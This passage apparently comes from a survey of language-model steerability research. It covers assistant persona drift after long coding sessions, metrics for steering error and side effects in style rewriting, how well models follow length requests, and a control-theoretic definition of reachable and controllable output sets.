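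The default assistant can drift too. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real programming sessions with coding agents, some with thousands of steps. They copied the sessions at various points and asked the model in each copy personal questions, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat a model typically answers that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it may choose Python. The same models also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 of how much the answers sounded like the usual assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one of the real sessions than after filler.

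The change often appeared by the first measurement and then stayed about the same, which does not fit a gradual loss of attention to the opening text. Passages from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A single short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected kind of answer reversed the drift in nearly all models tested, although control exchanges suggest that other interruptions may also work. Some drift is harmless, such as an opinion about Python, but in chats without tools, models with a coding session in their context also broke rules about output format and wrote longer answers.

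*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured activations along a direction that separates the assistant from other roles, similar to a persona vector, and reached a different result. In three open models, drift was most common in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. The two papers used different models, conversations and measures, so a change in how a model answers personal questions may not show up along that direction.

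### Hitting the target without changing anything else

Drift concerns whether a request keeps its effect. Even a single reply can miss a style request in two ways, by changing the requested attribute too much or too little, or by changing something else. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these errors separately in a rewriting task. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text is then a point $z$ in a space with four dimensions. Let $z_0$ be the original, $z^*$ the requested text, $\hat z$ the model's rewrite, and $e=z^*-\hat z$ the error. With $d$ as the direction from $z_0$ to $z^*$, scaled to length 1, the measures are

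$$\text{steering error}=\lVert e\rVert,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{|e\cdot d|}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert e-(e\cdot d)\,d\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}\approx0.22$. Difficulty rose by a third less than requested, so miscalibration is 0.33. Formality also rose by 0.2, as much as difficulty did, so the side effects are $0.2/\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx0.71$.

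Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news, social media, novels and synopses, and wrote 32 requests for each. Each request asked for changes to three attributes, in words such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". They grouped the scores into coarse steps that matched these words, so that a model would not lose points over the exact size of a "slight" change.

The median steering error was 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.43 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.77 for randomly chosen levels. Larger models were better at getting the size of a change right, with miscalibration falling from 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.72, about the same as in the invented example.

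Some side effects occurred because certain attributes usually appear together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.40 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it changed them in opposite directions. Ficler and Goldberg's LSTM also had trouble with unusual combinations, because labels are correlated with other attributes.

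More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but did little about side effects, even when they included an instruction to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a steering error of 0.40, lower than any model achieved on its first attempt. Each further doubling lowered the error by at most 0.03.

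Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning with the steering error as a penalty, using only difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, while 128 attempts by the untrained model reached only 0.21. Average side effects did not fall (0.15 before and 0.16 after), but the untrained model had avoided them in 13% of cases by returning the text unchanged, which the trained model never did.

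These tests used formulas to score the attributes. The reading-difficulty formula counts words per sentence and syllables per word, and it might register side effects that a reader would not notice. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a related limit: control over language features and personality traits weakened as researchers specified the desired behaviour more narrowly.

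### Asking for a length

Length is the easiest style request to check, and models follow a range more reliably than an exact number. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B kept every critique within the requested range of 50 to 150 words. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, succeeded 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", but 28.9% of the time when told "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which requires the same thing.

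Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence also lowered success, from 54.9% to 36.7% in a comparison with nine of the models, so negative wording is not the whole explanation. The models' ranking also changed with the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N". GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off and no answer could exceed 120 tokens, so the results do not show what models can do when they have room to draft and count.

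*StoryScope* (2026) had five models write about 10,270 stories each, from prompts that specified an approximate length. The requested lengths averaged 6,242 words.

| Model | Average words | Average error | Within 10% of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 39.9% | 12.8% |
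| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

Three of the models wrote about half as much as requested. GPT-5.4 was close on average because stories that were too long offset others that were too short, but it had the largest error on individual stories.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, investigated why models miss length targets by asking 26 earlier models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, missing exact targets by 13% on average, while 20 of the models missed by more than 25%. When asked how long their own texts were, the models tended to underestimate short ones and overestimate long ones. GLM-4-9B reported the requested length regardless of how much it had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, sometimes counted the words in a draft and revised it, which helped with short texts but not with long ones. At 8,192 words, models also stopped early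 or refused the task in more than 10% of cases.

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) supports the idea that length control is limited mainly by how well models count. Among the Qwen 3 models it tested, those that estimated the length of a text more accurately also controlled length better. Kikuchi and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2016 by using a countdown computed by a program.

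### A definition of controllability

These experiments measure how often a model obeys, but a model might also be unable to produce some styles at all in certain conversations. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow a definition from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems. Its parts are an opening $x_0$ that starts the conversation, a set of possible requests, and a measuring function that assigns each text a value $y$, such as its level of formality. The reachable set contains every value that turns up with probability at least $p$ by turn $t$ when the requests are drawn at random:

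$$R_{t,p}(x_0)=\{\,y: P(y_t=y\mid x_0)\ge p\,\}$$

The $\alpha$-controllable set contains the values that are reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of openings:

$$C_t^{\alpha}=\{\,y: P_{x_0}\left[\,y\in R_{t,p}(x_0)\,\right]\ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

Suppose there are three levels of formality (informal, neutral and formal), with one request for each. The model can produce formal text after every opening, neutral text after 92% of openings and informal text after 70%, perhaps because it stays formal once a conversation has begun like a business letter. With $\alpha=0.1$, the controllable set is {neutral, formal}, which is two thirds of the levels. No choice among the three requests will reliably produce informal text with this model.

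The definition does not require the model to do what the user asks. A model that always wrote informally when asked for formal text, and formally when asked for informal text, would count as fully controllable, because each level of formality can still be reached with some request. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure how far each result is from the request.

A tester can estimate the reachable set by sampling, without access to the model's internals. To find every value that has probability at least $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$, the number of samples $m$ for $N$ possible values must satisfy

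$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With three levels, $p=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 39 texts per opening. The chance that one such value appears in none of the $m$ samples is at most $(1-p)^m$. The formula comes from summing this bound over the $N$ values.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write stories at a given level of formality, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. After each story, the model received its score and feedback on whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without example stories, none of the models could reach the whole scale within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could get within 0.1 of any point on the scale by the fifth turn, from at least 90% of openings, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The feedback often made the models overcorrect.

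Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the scale, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average when given no examples, compared with 0.33 for random formality. Part of this error probably comes from the request, since "formality 0.3" has no agreed meaning until examples show how the classifier uses the scale. Gemma3-4B had almost perfect accuracy when asked for a string of 1 to 10 characters, where the number has a clear meaning. The statistical guarantee holds only for the chosen openings, requests and measuring function, so a developer who rewords the request has to run the test again.
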